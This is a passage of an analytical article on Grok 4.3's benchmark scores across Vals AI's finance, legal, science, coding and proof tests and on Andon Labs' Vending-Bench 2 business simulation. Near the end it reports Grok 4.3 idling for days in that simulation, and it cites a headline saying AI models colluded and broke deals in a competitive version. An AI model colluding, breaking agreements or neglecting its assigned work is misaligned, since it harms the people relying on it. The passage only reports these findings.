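Grok 4.3 scored 48.28% on the index and took an average of 8 minutes 54 seconds per test. Vals AI's launch-day note lists an average of 9 minutes 44 seconds and a cost of $0.38 per test. The difference in times suggests that Vals AI recalculated the results after one of the changes in May. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.3 ranked 13th at launch, but it is unclear whether that ranking was for the whole index or only for coding and mathematics.

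The first change, four days after the release, removed CaseLaw v2, on which Grok 4.3 had its clearest lead, but that test had only 8% of the weight. Replacing CorpFin v2 in August mattered more, as the finance averages before and after the change show. These averages use each model's full Finance Agent v2 score and weight both finance tests equally.

| Model | Finance average with CorpFin v2 | With the Excel Modeling Benchmark instead |
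|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 28% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 51% |
| Grok 4.6 | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 58% |

Grok 4.3 averaged 28% on the finance tests, so it would have needed about 72% on the coding and legal tests to reach 48.28% on the August version. Its 48.28% must therefore come from an earlier version.

Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) lists 47.65% for Grok 4.3's predecessor, almost the same as Grok 4.3's score. That figure probably comes from yet another version of the index, because Grok 4.3's gains on CorpFin v2 and Finance Agent v2 alone should have put it about 4 points ahead.

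### Finance Agent v2: finding the documents first

Finance Agent v2 asks the model questions about listed companies without giving it any documents. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) says the questions demand the analytical depth expected of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The published scores come from 450 secret questions, and the model has up to two hours for each.

The model can use six tools, and it decides which to use and when. They let it search the US Securities and Exchange Commission's archive of company reports, search the web, download a page, look up information in downloaded pages, calculate, and retrieve past share prices.

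In one of Vals AI's examples, the question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer. US rules require insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, up to 85% depending on the type of plan, and to pay back money if they spend less. An agent could work through the question like this:

1. It finds Centene's annual reports for both years.
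2. It looks up the medical costs and the premium revenue in each.
3. It divides costs by revenue.
4. It compares the results with the legal minimum.

In millions of dollars, the calculation is:

2025: 157,702/171,556 = 91.9%

2020: 86,264/100,055 = 86.2%

Centene as a whole was above the minimum in both years, but closer to it in 2020. The rules apply to individual plans, and some of Centene's did owe money. The 2020 report also contains a larger figure, $103,800 million, which includes revenue from services. Dividing by that gives 83.1%, which is below 85% and could lead the agent to conclude that Centene owed a rebate.

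The grading is harsh on such mistakes. Each question has several weighted checks, and some of them are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. The score for a question is:

score = (sum of weight × result for each check)/(sum of weights), or 0 if the answer fails any dealbreaker

Suppose a question has a dealbreaker with a weight of 3 and two minor checks with a weight of 1 each. An answer that fails only one minor check gets 80%, but an answer that fails the dealbreaker gets 0% even if it passes both minor checks. Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the answers.

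### Equal at reading, 14 points apart at research

Grok 4.3 scored 37.73% on Finance Agent v2, ranking 67th of 81 by late October 2026. Vals AI's *News* (2026) dates the test's release to 12 May, so Grok 4.3 had no launch-day rank on it. About a dozen models that were available by then scored higher, including the small GPT-5.4 Mini with 45.36%.

The next table shows five models that scored within half a point of one another on CorpFin v2, where the model receives the contract along with the question.

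| Model | CorpFin v2 | Finance Agent v2 | Cost per Finance Agent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.42% | 51.76% | $4.15 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68.10% | 48.27% | $0.32 |
| Inkling | 68.57% | 46.60% | $1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.53% | 37.73% | $0.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.26% | 35.79% | $0.29 |

On Finance Agent v2, the same five models' scores span 16 points. One reason may be that research takes many steps and a single bad one can ruin the result. If a task has five steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes 59% of tasks (0.9⁵ = 0.59). At 85% per step, it completes 44%. Real steps aren't independent, and a good agent detects some of its mistakes, but a small difference in reliability can still produce a large difference in results.

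Vals AI also found that stronger models use the calculator more once they have the right source, while weaker ones keep searching without getting closer to an answer. On a question about valuing a company, Claude Opus 4.7 passed most checks after 12 turns. GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, mostly doing one calculation at a time, and its final numbers were close but not accurate enough.

Grok 4.3 scored 9.2 points higher than Grok 4.20, which scored 28.49% and ranked 75th. With 450 questions, the standard error of Grok 4.3's score is at most 2.3 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. Part of it may come from doing more work per question, since Grok 4.3 used 808,000 tokens on each, almost twice as many as Grok 4.20, and took 10 minutes instead of 6. The cost rose by only 6 cents because of xAI's price cut.

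Even so, Grok 4.3 was not especially good value here, because a higher-scoring model was already available for less. Grok 4.3 cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, but Z.AI's GLM-5.1 scored 44.79% at $0.62 per question and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 41.50% at $0.21. Both were on the market when Grok 4.3 came out.

Even the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 65.40%, and the best score in the hardest category, financial modelling, was 34.5%. Vals AI has since moved to version 2.1 and no longer tests new models on version 2.

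### Law, science, coding and mathematics

Results on LegalBench, an academic collection of short legal reasoning tasks, suggest that Grok 4.3 was better at legal text than Grok 4.20. Grok 4.3 scored 84.46% and Grok 4.20 scored 77.74%. In November, they ranked 32nd and 109th of 151 models. The gain is about ten times its standard error, whereas Grok 4.3's lead on the case law test could have been luck. But good models have similar scores on LegalBench. Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 ranked 17th with 85.97%, only 1.5 points more than Grok 4.3.

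Grok 4.3 was also still good at science exam questions. It scored 91.41%, ranking 22nd of 138. The score is almost certainly from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, because it equals 362 correct answers out of 396, or two attempts at each of that test's 198 questions. The score listed in the same place for Grok 4.20 was 88.64%.

Grok 4.3 showed less progress in coding. Its score of 71.40% appears to be from SWE-bench Verified, since it equals exactly 357 of that test's 500 tasks and has the standard error expected for 500 tasks. Grok 4.20 scored 72.20%, or four tasks more. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign of improvement either. Grok 4.5 later reached 86.60%. On SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use packaged instructions called skills, Grok 4.3 scored 40.64% and ranked 29th of 35, while Grok 4.5 ranked second with 66.03%.

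These results agree with what Vals AI said at launch. According to VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, Vals AI found that Grok 4.3 had improved in some areas of coding but was still weak at general coding tasks. Vals AI also said that the model "struggles with difficult math problems" and scored only 11% on ProofBench.

ProofBench is one of Vals AI's own tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 100 secret problems from analysis, algebra, probability, number theory and logic, at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. The model gets each theorem in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean 4, a programming language for proofs. It has up to 40 turns to write a proof, and can run code and search Mathlib, a library of results already proved in Lean.

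Lean, the program that checks each proof, either accepts or rejects it, so there is no partial credit and no need for a judge model. Grok 4.3's score therefore means that it proved 11 of the 100 theorems. The standard error is 3.1 points, so its exact level is uncertain, but it is clearly weak on this test. The low score may not reflect mathematical ability alone, because a model can understand why a theorem is true and still fail to write a proof that Lean accepts.

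### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models run small businesses, published the harshest assessment at launch. It called Grok 4.3 a "big regression" on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model operates a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs wrote that the model had "narcolepsy problems", "preferring to sleep for multiple days in a row over taking actions".

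Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated business in which the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries may arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. The score is how much money the business has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

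*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes more of the rules. The business starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. Sleeping through one night is normal, since the vending machine sells drinks and snacks without help, but a model that sleeps for many days leaves the machine empty and suppliers and customers waiting for replies.

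The simulation also deletes old messages once the conversation exceeds about 69,000 tokens, so Grok 4.3's million-token context window did not help. The model had to write itself notes and reminders and act on them weeks later.

VentureBeat speculated that constant reasoning might sometimes lead to paralysis or excessive caution. But Grok 4.20 could reason too, so reasoning alone would not explain why the newer model did worse. The business also has to pay for the text the model writes, which is a small incentive to do less, but every other model faced the same charge.

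The size of the regression is unclear because neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported how much money Grok 4.3 made. xAI does not appear to have replied to Andon Labs or to Vals AI's criticism.

In a talk for AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, Andon Labs said a typical task takes about 10 turns on τ²-Bench, 30 on Finance Agent and 2,000 on Vending-Bench 2. Grok 4.3 was near the top on τ²-Bench, well behind on Finance Agent, and worse than its predecessor on Vending-Bench 2. The tests differ in too many other ways to show that length was the cause. Still, Grok 4.3's 98% on phone support calls clearly did not predict how it would behave when left alone for thousands of steps.

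Other models also had trouble with the vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version with three machines on the same street. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate for the ordinary version.

### Later Grok models on the index

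xAI's next models did much better on the Vals Index, but other companies improved faster in the autumn.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 71.82% | 6th of 46 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 October | 54.95% | Not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 November | 56.53% | 23rd of 43 |

Vals AI tested Grok 4.6 one day before replacing two of the index's five tests and adding two legal ones, so Grok 4.7's lower score does not mean that the newer model was worse. Grok 4.5 scored 44.72% on one of the harder versions and ranks 37th of 45. Vals AI no longer lists Grok 4.3 on the index.

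According to Vals AI's home page, five other companies had a model that scored higher than Grok 4.7 on 6 October. By 21 November at least nine did, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Grok 4.7 had also lost the price advantage that made Grok 4.3 attractive in April. Grok 4.7 cost $11.63 per test, and 18 of the 22 models ranked above it cost less. One of them, Meta's Muse Ember, scored 58.07% at 15 cents per test.
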